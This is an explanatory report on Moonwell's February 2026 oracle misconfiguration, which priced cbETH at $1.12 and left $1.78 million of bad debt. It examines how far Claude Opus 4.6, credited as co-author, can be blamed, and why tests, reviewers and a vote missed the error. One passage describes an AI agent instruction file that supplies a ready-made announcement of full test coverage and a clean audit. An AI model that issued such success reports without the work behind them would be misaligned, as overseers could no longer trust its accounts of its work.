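# The Moonwell loss of February 2026 and the code co-written by Claude Opus 4.6

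## What Moonwell is and what happened on 15 February 2026

Moonwell is a cryptocurrency lending platform. On 15 February 2026, a software update caused it to value a token worth about $2,200 at $1.12. Automated traders paid next to nothing for the tokens that borrowers had pledged as security, leaving the platform with $1,779,044.83 of loans that nobody was likely to repay. The public record of the update listed Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, as a co-author of the code. The security auditor Krum Pashov pointed this out, and Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* called the faulty component "vibe-coded", a term for software that an AI writes and people accept with little or no review. Others replied that ordinary testing catches this kind of error whoever writes the code. Pashov later softened his criticism, granting that a senior developer could have made the same mistake, according to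 Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration*.

Moonwell's loss was about $1.78 million, the sum of unpaid loans in eleven different tokens. Rekt's *Moonwell*, an article of 21 February 2026 on a site that covers crypto failures, itemises them. A figure of $1.87 million also circulates, but the itemised list does not support it. Moonwell put borrowers' own losses, which are a separate amount, at about $2.68 million across roughly 181 borrowers, according to The Cryptonomist's *Moonwell recovery plan proposes $2.68M cbETH compensation and governance shake-up on Base* (2026). That article is AI-assisted, though a report reposted by the crypto exchange MEXC gives the same numbers.

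### How a lending protocol works

A lending protocol lets people lend and borrow tokens without a bank. It is a set of smart contracts, which are programs stored on a blockchain that run as written. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in agreement. Lenders deposit tokens into a common pool and earn interest, and borrowers pay interest to draw from the pool. The contracts cannot check a borrower's income or enforce a debt in court, so a borrower must first deposit tokens, called collateral, worth more than the loan.

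In an example with made-up percentages, someone deposits one cbETH, the token at the centre of the Moonwell case, when it is worth $2,200. The protocol lends up to 75 percent of this collateral's value, so the depositor can borrow up to $1,650. They borrow $1,200 in USDC, a token designed to hold its value at one dollar. They now have dollars to spend and still own the cbETH, which is the usual reason for borrowing this way instead of selling.

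The contracts need a current price to work out the limit, but a smart contract cannot look one up on the internet. A component called an oracle supplies the price by reading price feeds, each of which publishes a single rate, such as ether in dollars. Moonwell uses feeds from Chainlink, a large provider. According to a Moonwell governance text on the voting site Goverland, feeds of this type post a new price to the blockchain at set intervals and whenever the market has moved by more than a set percentage.

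If cbETH then falls to $1,500, the limit drops to $1,125, which is less than the $1,200 debt, and the protocol opens the loan to liquidation. Anyone may repay part of the debt in exchange for collateral worth somewhat more. A liquidator who repays $500 might receive $550 of cbETH, for a profit of $50. The borrower then owes $700 against $950 of collateral, which is back within the limit. The protocol has no staff to call in loans, so it depends on traders who run bots that search for such loans around the clock.

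Liquidation works only while the collateral is worth more than the debt. If cbETH dropped to $800 before anyone liquidated the loan, the whole deposit would not cover the $1,200 debt. The borrower would have no reason to pay $1,200 to get back $800, and at least $400 would become bad debt, which no collateral covers and which is unlikely to be repaid. The lenders who supplied the borrowed tokens bear that loss unless the protocol covers it from its reserves.

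All of this depends on the oracle's price. If that price were $1.12 in the same example, the borrower's limit would fall to 84 cents against a debt of $1,200, even though the value of the cbETH had not changed.

### Why one cbETH is worth more than one ETH

Ether (ETH) is the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Holders can stake it, which means locking it up to help secure the network in return for more ether. The American exchange Coinbase stakes ether for customers and issues cbETH, a token that represents the staked ether. Customers can trade cbETH or borrow against it while the ether stays locked.

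The rewards increase the amount of ether each cbETH represents, rather than the number of tokens, so the value of one cbETH in ether slowly rises. By February 2026 one cbETH was worth about 1.12 ETH, or about $2,200 with ether at a little under $2,000. The faulty update left out the multiplication that converts the value in ether to dollars.

### Moonwell's networks and size

Moonwell began on Moonbeam, a network in the Polkadot family of blockchains, and then spread to Base, which Coinbase runs (Miller, 2026, *Moonwell Expands to Ethereum with New Lending Proposal*). In February 2026 it was active on Base, Optimism and Moonbeam. A fourth deployment, on Moonriver, had closed on 29 January after Chainlink decided to end its price feeds there.

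According to Protos, Moonwell held tokens worth about $90 million in February, down from a peak of $380 million in August 2025. DL News' *How an attacker spent just $1,808 to hold an entire crypto project* put the figure at about $85 million in March. By late August it had fallen to $71.5 million, including $68.2 million on Base, according to The Defiant's *Moonwell Loses $8.7 Million To MAMO Price Manipulation On Base*.

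The $1.78 million loss was about 2 percent of $90 million, but it was roughly equal to Moonwell's reserves on Base in November 2025, which a proposal on Goverland put at about $1.7 million. Moonwell already had more bad debt than those reserves could cover. On 10 October 2025, during a market crash, Chainlink's prices drifted away from those on the exchanges on Base, which led to $12 million of liquidations and $1.7 million of bad debt. On 4 November, an oracle valued one wrsETH, another token based on staked ether, at around 1.65 million ETH, or some $5.8 billion. An attacker began borrowing against it within 30 seconds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell accrues almost $3.7 million of bad debt after oracle malfunction*.

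February's loss brought the bad debt from the three incidents to about $7.2 million. Web3 Is Going Just Great calls February's the second oracle misconfiguration, leaving out October's, while Protos counts three oracle malfunctions. Harrison (2026), in *Moonwell's latest $9M attack marks four incidents in a year*, adds the August 2026 attack and describes all four as pricing-related. That description fits the four better than "oracle malfunction" does, because the August attacker pushed up the market price of a thinly traded token and didn't need a faulty feed.

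### Who runs it

Holders of Moonwell's token, WELL, decide changes to its contracts, and no board can order one. They vote on numbered proposals, with votes weighted by the number of tokens they hold. In a typical vote from November 2025, listed in DefiLlama's *Moonwell Governance*, 91.59 percent of the votes cast favoured using reserves to pay off the October bad debt. Voting power can be cheap. In March 2026, according to DL News, an attacker spent $1,808 and 11 minutes to put forward a proposal that would have handed over the entire protocol.

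An approved proposal takes effect only after a timelock, a mandatory delay that gives users time to inspect the decision and withdraw their money if they dislike it. For an oracle change, the vote and the delay together take at least five days, even when the change fixes a mistake.

The proposal that went wrong, MIP-X43, was meant to bring Moonwell income from liquidations. When a new price makes a loan open to liquidation, the first trader to act makes a profit, and traders will pay to be first. This profit is called oracle extractable value, or OEV. An OEV wrapper is a contract placed around a price feed so that the protocol keeps some of the money. Moonwell had already switched on wrappers for three feeds under an earlier proposal, and MIP-X43 extended them to all its remaining markets on Base and Optimism, according to BlockSec's *Weekly Web3 Security Incident Roundup* (2026). This replaced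 the price source of many tokens at once, including cbETH on Base.

Some settings may need to change in less than five days, and for those Moonwell relies on an outside risk manager, Anthias Labs. Anthias can quickly change each token's supply cap and borrow cap, which limit how much users may deposit and borrow. The caps restrict only new deposits and loans, so they can't correct a price or protect an existing loan. In mid-2025, about 83 percent of token holders' votes were in favour of also giving Anthias a seat on Moonwell's security council.

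### Commits, pull requests and AI coding assistants

Moonwell's developers keep their code on GitHub, a website where programmers store software and work on it together. A commit is a saved set of changes with a short message describing them. A pull request proposes adding one or more commits to the main version of the code. Other people can read the changes line by line, comment and ask for corrections before someone merges them. A core Moonwell contributor submitted the code for MIP-X43 as pull request 578.

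An AI coding assistant is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text and code) that writes or edits software on request. Some assistants only suggest the next few lines. Others open files, change them, run the tests and prepare the commit. The programmer decides how closely to review the result, which is why the phrase "vibe coding" causes confusion. Strictly, it means accepting the output with little or no review, but many people use it for any work involving an AI, including code that a programmer has read carefully.

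A commit message can credit a second author in a line that begins "Co-Authored-By". In the Moonwell code, that line named Claude Opus 4.6. This is evidence that the model contributed to a commit, but it does not show which lines of code the model wrote. Rekt quotes Cos, of the security firm SlowMist, who that week called Opus 4.6 "Claude's latest and strongest model", so the error cannot be blamed on an outdated tool. Anthropic has since replaced Opus 4.6 with newer models.

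### Timeline

Times are in UTC, the international reference time.

- About 10 February 2026 or earlier: Moonwell's developers merge pull request 578. The date is an inference from the five days or more that the vote and the timelock take.
- Before 15 February: WELL holders approve MIP-X43 with 99.1 percent in favour.
- 15 February, 18:01: MIP-X43 takes effect and the price of cbETH on Base becomes $1.12. Bots start liquidating loans in the same block, the batch of transactions that carried the change. BlockSec dates the incident 16 February because it uses a clock eight hours ahead, on which the time was 2:01 in the morning. The two accounts agree on the moment.
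- 15 February, about 18:05: Anthias Labs notices the price and cuts the borrow cap for cbETH to 0.01. Liquidations of existing loans continue, since a new oracle setting needs a vote.
- 18 February: the last day of the period for which Moonwell later offers compensation. The Cryptonomist gives the first day as 14 February, a day before the faulty price existed.
- 18 February: an incident monitor run by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, lists the loss as an AI incident. The entry, OECD's *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026), is itself AI-generated text, and it concedes that a human developer could have made the same error.
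- 19 February: news outlets report Moonwell's repayment plan. It offers the affected borrowers about $310,000 at once and the remaining $2.37 million or so out of future income over up to 12 months, if token holders agree.

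## How the price of cbETH was set at $1.12

MIP-X43 was meant to earn Moonwell a share of liquidation profits through OEV wrappers. For cbETH on Base, the wrapper used the wrong price feed, so Moonwell's oracle reported the value of cbETH in ether as its value in dollars.

### Who profits from a price update

Market prices keep moving between updates of a price feed, so a single update can open a batch of loans to liquidation at once. *Structural OEV Elimination through State Synchronization* describes how the liquidations follow in separate transactions, which anyone can race to submit. The profit available to the winners is called oracle extractable value (OEV).

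In the earlier example of a liquidation, it was the liquidator's $50 profit. Chainlink (2025) calculates it the same way, as collateral minus debt, but treats the result as an upper limit because liquidators also have costs. For instance, selling a lot of collateral quickly pushes its price down.

The liquidator also has to share the profit. On Ethereum, traders called searchers bid to have their transaction placed immediately after the price update, and the bids go to the parties that assemble blocks and add them to the chain. According to Chainlink's *Introducing Smart Value Recapture (SVR)*, these groups take all of the money, leaving none for the lending protocol. Chainlink has a commercial interest in this claim because it offers a service that redirects the money.

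### How the wrapper worked

In December 2024, Moonwell's token holders considered three proposals for capturing this profit. PGov summarised them for the vote in *Evaluating OEV Solutions for Moonwell*. Solidity Labs, a smart contract developer, proposed a system that ran entirely on the blockchain and kept Moonwell's existing Chainlink feeds. RedStone and Api3, which supply their own price feeds, made the other two proposals.

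Moonwell began using the Solidity Labs wrapper on Base and Optimism in February 2025 (Connor, 2025, *Upgrade Moonwell’s Liquidation Incentive Recapture on Optimism’s ETH/USD Market*). When Chainlink posted a new price, the wrapper delayed it for 10 seconds. A liquidator could pay Moonwell to release the price immediately and act on it before anyone who waited. If nobody paid, the new price took effect after the delay and liquidations went ahead as usual, but Moonwell received nothing from them.

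The wrapper earned almost nothing in its first months. It set its charge as a multiple of the tip that a trader adds to a transaction's basic network fee, so the charge did not depend on the size of the liquidation. Between 25 February and 7 July 2025, liquidations on Base produced $537,634.77 of extractable value, and Moonwell received $7.00. Liquidators paid for early release in 223 of 7,515 cases. On Optimism, Moonwell received 55 cents out of $97,121.80. Connor worked for Api3 and wanted Moonwell to replace the wrapper with Api3's auctions in one market, so the choice of comparison is not neutral. Token holders rejected the idea with 62 percent of the votes.

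These figures may not describe the wrapper in MIP-X43, because Moonwell's developers were working on a code branch named "fix/oev-wrapper" in November 2025 and the rollout had since begun with an earlier proposal, MIP-X38. The figures still give a sense of the money at stake. Liquidations on the two networks together produced about $4,800 of extractable value a day in that period. At that rate, even a wrapper that captured every dollar would have taken about a year to earn the $1.78 million that Moonwell lost.

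Delaying prices also carries a risk, because collateral can lose value in the meantime. Chainlink studied this for Aave, another lending protocol, and found that a delay of three blocks, or 36 seconds on Ethereum, required only a small increase in the bonus that liquidators receive, ranging from 0.45 percent for bitcoin to 0.69 percent for Aave's own token. Delay did not contribute to the February loss, because the cbETH wrapper would have produced the wrong price with or without it.

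### Two feeds for one price

Most people think of a token's price in dollars, but the feed at the centre of this case gives the price of cbETH in ether. Turning that into dollars takes a second feed, for the price of ether:

cbETH/USD = cbETH/ETH × ETH/USD

In this notation, the first name is the asset and the second is the currency of its price, so cbETH/ETH is the price of one cbETH in ether. Multiplying it by ETH/USD cancels out the ether and gives the price of one cbETH in dollars.

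Anthias Labs valued the 1,096.317 cbETH that liquidators took at $2.44 million, according to Cryptonewz (2026). That is about $2,226 for each token. At 1.12 ETH per cbETH, it implies an ether price of about $1,987. With these rounded figures, the calculation that Moonwell's oracle should have made was:

1.12 ETH per cbETH × $1,987 per ETH ≈ $2,226 per cbETH

The contract that does this multiplication, called a composite oracle, reads two feeds and returns their product as a single price. Combining feeds is normal in crypto lending. Morpho, another lending protocol, gives the example of pricing WBTC, a token that represents bitcoin, in USDC. This calculation uses feeds for WBTC in bitcoin, bitcoin in dollars and USDC in dollars.

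Moonwell had used the technique for years. Halborn's *Contracts V2 Updates*, a security audit from July and August 2023, lists ChainlinkCompositeOracle.sol among the contracts it covers. A market created on Morpho in January 2025 also relies on a Moonwell composite oracle for LBTC, a bitcoin token.

After MIP-X43 took effect, Moonwell's oracle used the first number, 1.12, as the dollar price of cbETH without multiplying it by the price of ether. One cbETH was worth $2,226, so the oracle's price was too low by a factor of about 1,987, or about 99.95 percent. BlockSec gives the factor as about 2,200, but that is roughly the dollar price of one cbETH.

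The faulty price also no longer moved with the market. If ether had doubled in value that evening, Moonwell would still have priced cbETH at $1.12. Only the slow growth of staking rewards could have raised that price.

### The wrong entry in the settings

BlockSec traced the error to ChainlinkOracleConfigs.sol, which sets the oracle for each token. The settings are in the file's constructor, code that runs once, when a contract is created. For cbETH on Base, the constructor listed "cbETHETH_ORACLE", the feed for the price of cbETH in ether, instead of the composite oracle.

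Because of that entry, Moonwell's deployment code created an OEV wrapper around the cbETH/ETH feed. When MIP-X43 took effect, it called setFeed() on ChainlinkOracle, the contract that supplies prices to the rest of Moonwell, and made the wrapper the price source for cbETH. From then on, ChainlinkOracle received 1.12 and passed it on as a price in dollars.

On BlockSec's account, the multiplication was part of the composite oracle, and the setting for cbETH bypassed that oracle. Nobody had to write a formula, and the correction would have been to replace one name in the file with another. Rekt describes the fault as "a single missing multiplication", which is accurate about the result but could suggest that a programmer had to write a formula and left out half of it. BlockSec's version is the better guide to the cause because it identifies the file, the entry and the function that put the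 entry into effect.

Moonwell's records indicate that its developers knew the difference between the two kinds of price source. A November 2025 commit, *Merge branch 'main' into fix/oev-wrapper*, which is available in a mirrored copy, adds two entries for wrsETH to the project's list of contract addresses: CHAINLINK_wrsETH_ETH_EXCHANGE_RATE and CHAINLINK_wrsETH_COMPOSITE_ORACLE. It adds both entries for Base and for Optimism, and marks the older composite oracles as deprecated. If the copy is accurate, the team had dealt with this distinction about three months before MIP-X43.

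The names for wrsETH are also clearer than the one for cbETH. A reader can tell from "EXCHANGE_RATE" that the number may not be in dollars. "cbETHETH_ORACLE" includes both tokens' names but ends in "ORACLE", so someone skimming a long list of settings could easily take it for the finished price.

Another possible reason for the slip is that Moonwell had little experience using the wrapper with prices like that of cbETH. In July 2025, according to Connor, the wrapper did not support "hybrid feeds" such as the dollar price of wstETH, another token for staked ether. The dollar price of cbETH is also a hybrid feed. Moonwell must have removed this limitation before the wrapper could cover all its markets, so MIP-X43 may have been among the first proposals to use wrappers with hybrid feeds. Even so, Rekt reports that only one setting was wrong. Moonwell also had a wstETH market on Base, and if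 MIP-X43 covered it, at least one hybrid feed was set correctly. This makes a mistake in a single entry, whether by Claude Opus 4.6 or a person, seem more likely than a general misunderstanding of how to price these tokens.

### Why the software accepted the wrong feed

A smart contract reads a Chainlink feed by calling the function latestRoundData(), which returns the latest value and details such as the time of the update. The value is a whole number, and the feed gives the number of decimal places separately. With 18 decimal places, for example, 1.12 becomes 1,120,000,000,000,000,000. Nothing in that number shows whether it is an amount of ether or of dollars.

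Programming languages can catch some mistakes of this kind. The Solidity compiler, which turns the code into a form that the blockchain can run, rejects text where a contract requires a number. But an exchange rate and a dollar price are both whole numbers of the same type, so the compiler accepts one in place of the other. A Chainlink feed includes a short text description of what it measures, but the compiler does not compare that text with what the contract uses the feed for.

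A wrapper can go around either the raw feed or the composite oracle, and the lending contracts can read the result without any change to their own code. Developers value this compatibility. According to PGov's summary, RedStone and Api3 both advertised that their products worked with Moonwell's existing Chainlink interface and needed no code changes. RedStone also warned that changing a protocol's code could create unforeseen risks, and cited an upgrade at the lending protocol Compound that allowed the theft of $160 million worth of tokens. The Moonwell case shows that compatibility carries a risk too, because a wrong price source with the same interface connects as easily as the right one.

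The project's address list offers no protection either. Each new wrsETH entry in the November commit has an address, a name and a marker that the address belongs to a contract. The marker is "true" for both the exchange rate and the composite oracle, so only the name, which is meant for people to read, distinguishes them.

A price of $1.12 was absurd for cbETH but would be plausible for some other tokens. Moonwell also handles EURC, for example, a token that represents one euro and normally trades at a little over a dollar. A price that was zero, negative or unchanged for days would have suggested a fault whatever the token. The software could have detected that $1.12 was wrong only by comparing it with a known price for cbETH, and Moonwell had no such check.

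### Why Chainlink's feed was correct

Chainlink's feed correctly gave the value of cbETH as about 1.12 ether, but Moonwell's oracle, a separate contract, treated that number as dollars. Chainlink's *cbETH-ETH Exchange Rate*, the company's page for the feed on Base, classifies it as an exchange rate and lists ether as the currency of the price. Press accounts often call the incident an oracle failure, which could wrongly suggest that Chainlink supplied bad data.

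Web3 Is Going Just Great reports that in the November 2025 failure, by contrast, the Chainlink oracle itself gave a false value for wrsETH. Moonwell could have chosen the right feed, multiplied correctly and still ended up with an absurd price.

Rekt nevertheless attributes both incidents to a missing multiplication by the price of ether, but that cannot explain the November error. Omitting the price of ether, then about $3,500, would have made wrsETH about 3,500 times too cheap, but the oracle made it more than a million times too expensive.

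## What Claude Opus 4.6 is known to have written

The public evidence shows that Claude Opus 4.6 contributed to the code for MIP-X43, but not that it chose the wrong price feed for cbETH. Rekt attributes four edits to Claude, and the cbETH setting is not one of them.

### The commits in pull request 578

Protos reports that pull request 578, by a Moonwell core contributor, introduced the error, and that Claude co-authored the pull request as a whole. But a co-author line applies to a single commit, so Claude could have co-authored one commit while another introduced the error. Web3 Is Going Just Great describes the pull requests as "at least partially developed by an AI tool", which allows for this possibility.

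Accounts differ on how many commits carried the co-author line. Pashov wrote of "commits", while Rekt describes a single commit message. Both could be right, because GitHub lets developers combine ("squash") all the commits in a pull request into one when they merge it. The combined message can keep the original co-author lines, so Claude would then appear as co-author of the whole pull request, including any parts that a person wrote alone.

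Git, the software that records changes to the code, can show which commit last changed each line of a file. It should therefore identify the commit that put the faulty setting, "cbETHETH_ORACLE", in the entry for cbETH in ChainlinkOracleConfigs.sol. If the developers squashed the pull request into one commit, someone would have to look through the original commits instead. Rekt, Protos and BlockSec do not report the result of such a search, so it remains unknown whether a commit with the co-author line introduced the setting.

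### How the co-author line gets there

Programmers use "Co-Authored-By" lines to share credit with colleagues, and some AI coding assistants now add them automatically. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, does so by default, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code settings*. The standard text is a note that Claude Code generated the commit and a co-author line with the model's name. Users can reword or remove this text.

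Claude Code credited Claude as a commit co-author by default well before the Moonwell loss. Pawar (2025), in *Customizing Claude Code Commit Authorship with includeCoAuthoredBy*, explained in June 2025 how to turn this off. Velazquez (2026), in *You can disable AI attribution in Claude Code commits*, described the same default on 17 February 2026, the day Pashov posted about Moonwell. If Moonwell's contributor used Claude Code, leaving the setting unchanged would have been enough to credit Claude.

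Pashov's post and Rekt's article name the model but not the assistant that ran it. Claude Code is the most likely one, because the line matches its standard format and Moonwell's code repository on GitHub contained instruction files for it. But other assistants can also run Claude models.

The co-author line is a poor measure of how much the model wrote. Velazquez and Pawar both report that Claude Code adds it to every commit, whatever the model's share of the work. A developer could type a setting by hand, ask Claude Code to commit the change and end up with Claude as co-author. But if Claude writes the code and the developer commits it without Claude Code, no line appears unless the developer adds one.

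The line also does not show whether anyone read the code, because it is the same whether a developer spends an hour checking Claude's work or accepts it unread. It therefore cannot establish whether Moonwell's code was "vibe-coded" in the strict sense.

### The four edits attributed to Claude

Rekt lists four contributions by Claude to the pull request but does not explain how it identified them. The simplest is the removal of an unused import of ProxyAdmin, a contract for managing upgrades. An import makes code from another file available, so removing one that nothing uses does not change what the program does.

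Claude also added an error handler, known as a try/catch, which attempts an operation and specifies what to do if it fails. Two entries in Moonwell's settings could use the same oracle, and the deployment code would then have tried to deploy the same thing twice. The handler let the code skip the second deployment.

Of the four edits, this one probably came closest to the faulty entry, because it dealt with how the deployment code processed the settings. But the handler only needed to detect that two entries shared an oracle, which it could do correctly even if the oracle was the wrong one for the token.

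The remaining two edits concern the validation of prices, and they may be parts of the same fix. A Chainlink feed returns its price as an int256, a whole number that can be negative. Contracts often convert it to a uint256, a type that has no negative numbers. In Solidity, an explicit conversion of −1 does not cause an error but produces a huge positive number:

−1 → 2²⁵⁶ − 1

If a program makes this conversion before checking that the price is above zero, a negative price passes the check. Rekt reports that Claude fixed the int256 validation and introduced the check `assertTrue(answer > 0)` to catch negative prices properly, which suggests that the earlier code had this kind of weakness.

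Claude worked on a new check of oracle prices in the same pull request that set cbETH at $1.12. The check was sound, but it ruled out only prices of zero or less, so it could not have caught the cbETH error.

All four edits look like corrections to existing code. Rekt also reports that GitHub's Copilot, another AI assistant, left four comments on the pull request. The matching numbers may be a coincidence, but automated reviewers often point out unused imports and faulty number checks. If Claude's edits responded to those comments, the main part of the pull request already existed, perhaps including the cbETH setting. The contributor could still have used Claude to write that part.

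### Signs of wider AI use at Moonwell

Moonwell's developers had prepared their repository for Claude by November 2025. The mirrored commit from that month, which merged Moonwell's main code into a branch for fixing the OEV wrapper, includes two instruction files. The files came from the main code, so they were not one developer's experiment on a side branch.

One of the files, CLAUDE.md, holds instructions that Claude Code loads when it starts. Moonwell's version had only one rule, to set the identification number to 0 in a list of proposals "when creating new proposals". This indicates that someone at Moonwell expected Claude to help prepare governance proposals like MIP-X43.

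The other file is 321 lines long and defines a specialised assistant called "solidity-engineer" for writing or reviewing Solidity code. Its instructions first assign the assistant the role of "a senior blockchain developer" and direct it to read Moonwell's documentation. Much of the rest appears to come from a general template. For instance, it covers digital collectibles and includes an instruction to coordinate with a "legal-advisor" agent.

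The file lists price oracles, oracle manipulation and oracle security among many other topics but gives no details. It has no instruction to check which currency a feed uses or to compare the feed's price with the market price. It does include a sample end-of-project message announcing 12 deployed contracts, complete test coverage and a security audit "with zero critical issues". The message is a template and does not describe real work, but giving a model a ready-made announcement of success seems unwise when the purpose is to find faults.

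Neither file proves that the contributor used this assistant for pull request 578. The assistant's "model: inherit" setting would have let it run on whichever Claude model the developer had selected, including Opus 4.6.

Protos also reports that people pointed to the contributor's GitHub profile, which showed more than 1,000 commits in a week. A person working eight hours every day would have to make a commit roughly every three and a half minutes to reach that total. This pace suggests that AI assistants or other automated tools produced many of the commits.

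The number is better evidence of how the contributor worked in general than of how they wrote the cbETH setting. A commit can be as small as a corrected spelling, and a GitHub profile can combine work from many projects. The developers had probably merged the pull request by 10 February, and Protos published its article after the loss on 15 February, so much of that busy week came after the faulty code was finished.

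### Who might have chosen the feed

The evidence doesn't show whether Claude wrote the faulty setting, edited the surrounding code without pointing out the mistake, or worked only on other parts while a person chose the setting.

If Claude wrote the setting, the commit that introduced it would probably have a co-author line, but that wouldn't be proof because the line can also appear on a commit that a person wrote. A transcript of the contributor's session with Claude would be much better evidence because it would include both the request and Claude's code. The request matters because a developer who asked for the cbETH/ETH feed by name would have made the mistake before Claude wrote anything.

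In *The Moonwell Oracle Exploit*, a post on the programmers' blogging site DEV Community, the blogger ohmygod guesses at "What AI Probably Did" and illustrates the guess with invented code. In the invented request, the developer tells the AI to use the cbETH/ETH feed, so the developer has already made the wrong choice. ohmygod nevertheless calls the request "probably correct" and blames the model for leaving out the second feed. The invented code also differs from the error that BlockSec found, where one entry bypassed an existing composite oracle.

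An investigator would need to show that a person wrote the setting and that Claude had read it before concluding that Claude overlooked somebody else's mistake. A coding assistant does not necessarily open every file in a project, or even in a pull request. Rekt criticises Claude for failing to flag the cbETH feed but gives no evidence that Claude had read the file. Claude could also have raised the problem in a conversation that the commits would not record, and the contributor could have missed or dismissed the warning.

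The best evidence that a person worked on the setting alone would be a commit without the co-author line, supported by session records or the contributor's own account. A missing line is usually weak evidence, because developers can turn the line off or commit AI-written code themselves. It would be somewhat stronger here, since the contributor evidently kept the line in other work.

Rekt's list is weak evidence that Claude did not write the setting, because it is the most detailed public account of the model's contributions and all four items concern other code. The list does not support Rekt's conclusion that "The AI made the error". However, it may be incomplete, and the signs of heavy AI use make it plausible that Claude wrote more of the pull request than those four edits.

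### How "co-authored" became "wrote"

Pashov made the best-known accusation on 17 February, two days after the loss. According to ForkLog, a crypto news site that reproduced the post, Pashov began by claiming that "Claude Opus 4.6 wrote vulnerable code". The post's evidence, the co-author lines on the project's commits, was weaker than that claim. Pashov ended by asking, "Is this the first hack of vibe-coded Solidity code?" Rekt credits both Pashov and a user called Irboz with bringing the co-author lines to public attention.

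Pashov later explained his reasoning to Cointelegraph, another crypto news site. He had inferred from the co-author lines that the developer was using Claude to write the code and that this had led to the vulnerability. The first inference is reasonable, but the second needs evidence that Claude wrote or influenced the cbETH setting, which the lines do not provide. Pashov also softened his criticism of the model, but the original claim had already spread.

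Some outlets repeated the evidence accurately. Cryptonewz's copy of a CoinDesk story from 18 February included Pashov's observation that commits tied to the proposal had Claude as a co-author. An article that MEXC reposted the same day went further, describing the loss as "one of the first major exploits directly linked to AI-generated Solidity code". It also attributed the error to code that Claude had partly written, qualifying this only with the word "apparently".

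The claim changed again in bitbank's Japanese coverage, titled *Claude Codeが生成した脆弱なコードによりブロックチェーン上で約178万ドルの損失が発生* (roughly, "Vulnerable code generated by Claude Code causes a loss of about $1.78 million on a blockchain"). The title names Claude Code as the tool, although Pashov's post had named only the model. Bitbank also describes the incident as reportedly the first hack of vibe-coded Solidity code, which Pashov had only raised as a question.

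Rekt quotes Cos, SlowMist's founder, calling the error a "very low-level mistake" and describing the co-author line as a "highlight" of the vulnerability. His comments gave the story more authority but added no new evidence about who wrote the code. A person could have made such a basic error as easily as a model, and Pashov had already found the co-author line.

An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor then made the attribution look more official. It states that Claude "co-authored faulty code for a price oracle" and describes the model's involvement as "a contributing factor to the vulnerability". A notice on the page warns readers not to report the text as the OECD's official view.

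The entry classifies the event as an AI incident on the basis of Claude's co-authorship and the financial loss. It does not address which commit contained the error. Anyone who cites the entry as confirmation that Claude caused the loss is relying on an automated summary whose only evidence of authorship is the co-author credit that Pashov had already publicised.

### Statements from Moonwell and Anthropic

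Moonwell declined to comment to Decrypt, a crypto news site. Its incident report, which Protos quotes, states that the oracle "used only the raw cbETH/ETH exchange rate" and calls this a misconfiguration. The quoted passages describe the software error but do not identify who or what chose the feed.

When Moonwell published its repayment plan, it attributed the liquidations to "protocol behavior linked to MIP‑X43" and ruled out market volatility and user error, according to MEXC's *Moonwell Introduces Recovery Plan And DAO Consolidation Strategy After Oracle Misconfiguration Incident*. Moonwell thus cleared the borrowers of blame without assigning it to the contributor or to Claude.

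Anthropic does not appear to have commented publicly. Rekt, Protos and ForkLog quote neither the company nor the contributor who submitted the pull request. The contributor is the person most likely to know how the cbETH entry got into the file, and may still have the session records that would show it.

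## Why tests, reviewers, an audit and a vote missed the error

Whoever chose the wrong feed for cbETH, the choice got past automated tests, GitHub's Copilot, human reviewers and a vote of token holders before it took effect. Moonwell's team also reported an audit by the security firm Halborn. As far as the public record shows, no one compared the new price of cbETH with the old one at any of these stages.

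### The tests Moonwell had

Pashov first believed that Moonwell had skipped testing and an audit. According to Cointelegraph, he later acknowledged the team's account that it had put unit and integration tests in a separate pull request and had commissioned an audit. Mikko Ohtamaa, of the trading software company Trading Strategy, also concluded that "tests existed, but there was no test case for price sanity", according to Rekt.

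A unit test runs one piece of code on its own, often with made-up inputs. For an OEV wrapper, it might use a stand-in feed that returns $2,200 and check that the wrapper returns $2,200 too. The wrapper would pass even if the real wrapper's settings named the wrong feed, because the test never reads those settings.

An integration test runs several parts together, such as the settings, the deployment code and the oracle. It can reveal a wrong connection between them only if it compares the resulting price with a number the developers know is about right.

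The only price test that Rekt describes is the one Claude introduced, `assertTrue(answer > 0)`, which fails if a price is zero or negative. The correct price of cbETH and the faulty one give the same result:

- 2,226 > 0 is true.
- 1.12 > 0 is true.

Even a price of $0.000000000000000001, the smallest above zero that a feed with 18 decimal places can return, would have passed the test. The test protects against a feed that returns nonsense, but Chainlink's cbETH feed was working correctly.

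Running more of the code in tests would not have helped either. Moonwell's instructions for its AI Solidity assistant include a goal of "100% test coverage", meaning that the tests run all of the code. The cbETH setting is in a constructor, which runs whenever a test creates the settings contract, so the setting would count as covered even if it named the wrong feed.

Keeping the tests in a separate pull request may have made the gap harder to see. A reviewer looking at the settings without the tests could easily have assumed that the tests checked the prices.

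### What a price-range check would have caught

A price-range check rejects a price that is too far from a known reference. With the old price as the reference and a tolerance of 5 percent, the rule is:

|new price − old price| ÷ old price ≤ 0.05

For an old price of $2,226, the check accepts anything from $2,114.70 to $2,337.30. It would have rejected the faulty price, which was 99.95 percent too low. The developers would not have needed to choose the tolerance carefully, because even a limit of 99 percent would have rejected any price below $22.26.

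The table compares the two tests for five possible prices of cbETH.

| New price | Error | Above zero? | Within 5 percent of $2,226? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,226 | None | Pass | Pass |
| $2,163 | 2.85 percent too low | Pass | Pass |
| $1,113 | 50 percent too low | Pass | Fail |
| $1.12 | 99.95 percent too low | Pass | Fail |
| $0 | 100 percent too low | Fail | Fail |

The second row uses the size of a real error at the lending protocol Aave, which in March 2026 priced the staked-ether token wstETH about 2.85 percent too low. The error led to about $26 million of liquidations, as Miller reported in *Aave's Oracle Incident Causes $26 Million in Liquidations* (2026). A price check with a 5 percent tolerance would have missed it. The error also arose in a safeguard, because two settings did not match in a component that caps the prices of such tokens. A price check therefore needs its own tests,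 since a mistake in it can harm the borrowers it should protect.

Developers can run a price-range check before a change takes effect or build it into the contracts as a permanent rule. A check before the change would have been enough to catch the February error, because the price was wrong from the moment the change took effect. Catching the wrsETH failure of November 2025 required a permanent rule, because a feed already in use began to report an absurd value.

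A permanent rule is harder to design. If the contracts reject a price, they must either keep using an old one or suspend borrowing and liquidations. In a real crash, suspending liquidations could leave the protocol with more bad debt. The permitted range must therefore be wide enough for genuine market moves, but even a range that let prices halve would have excluded $1.12.

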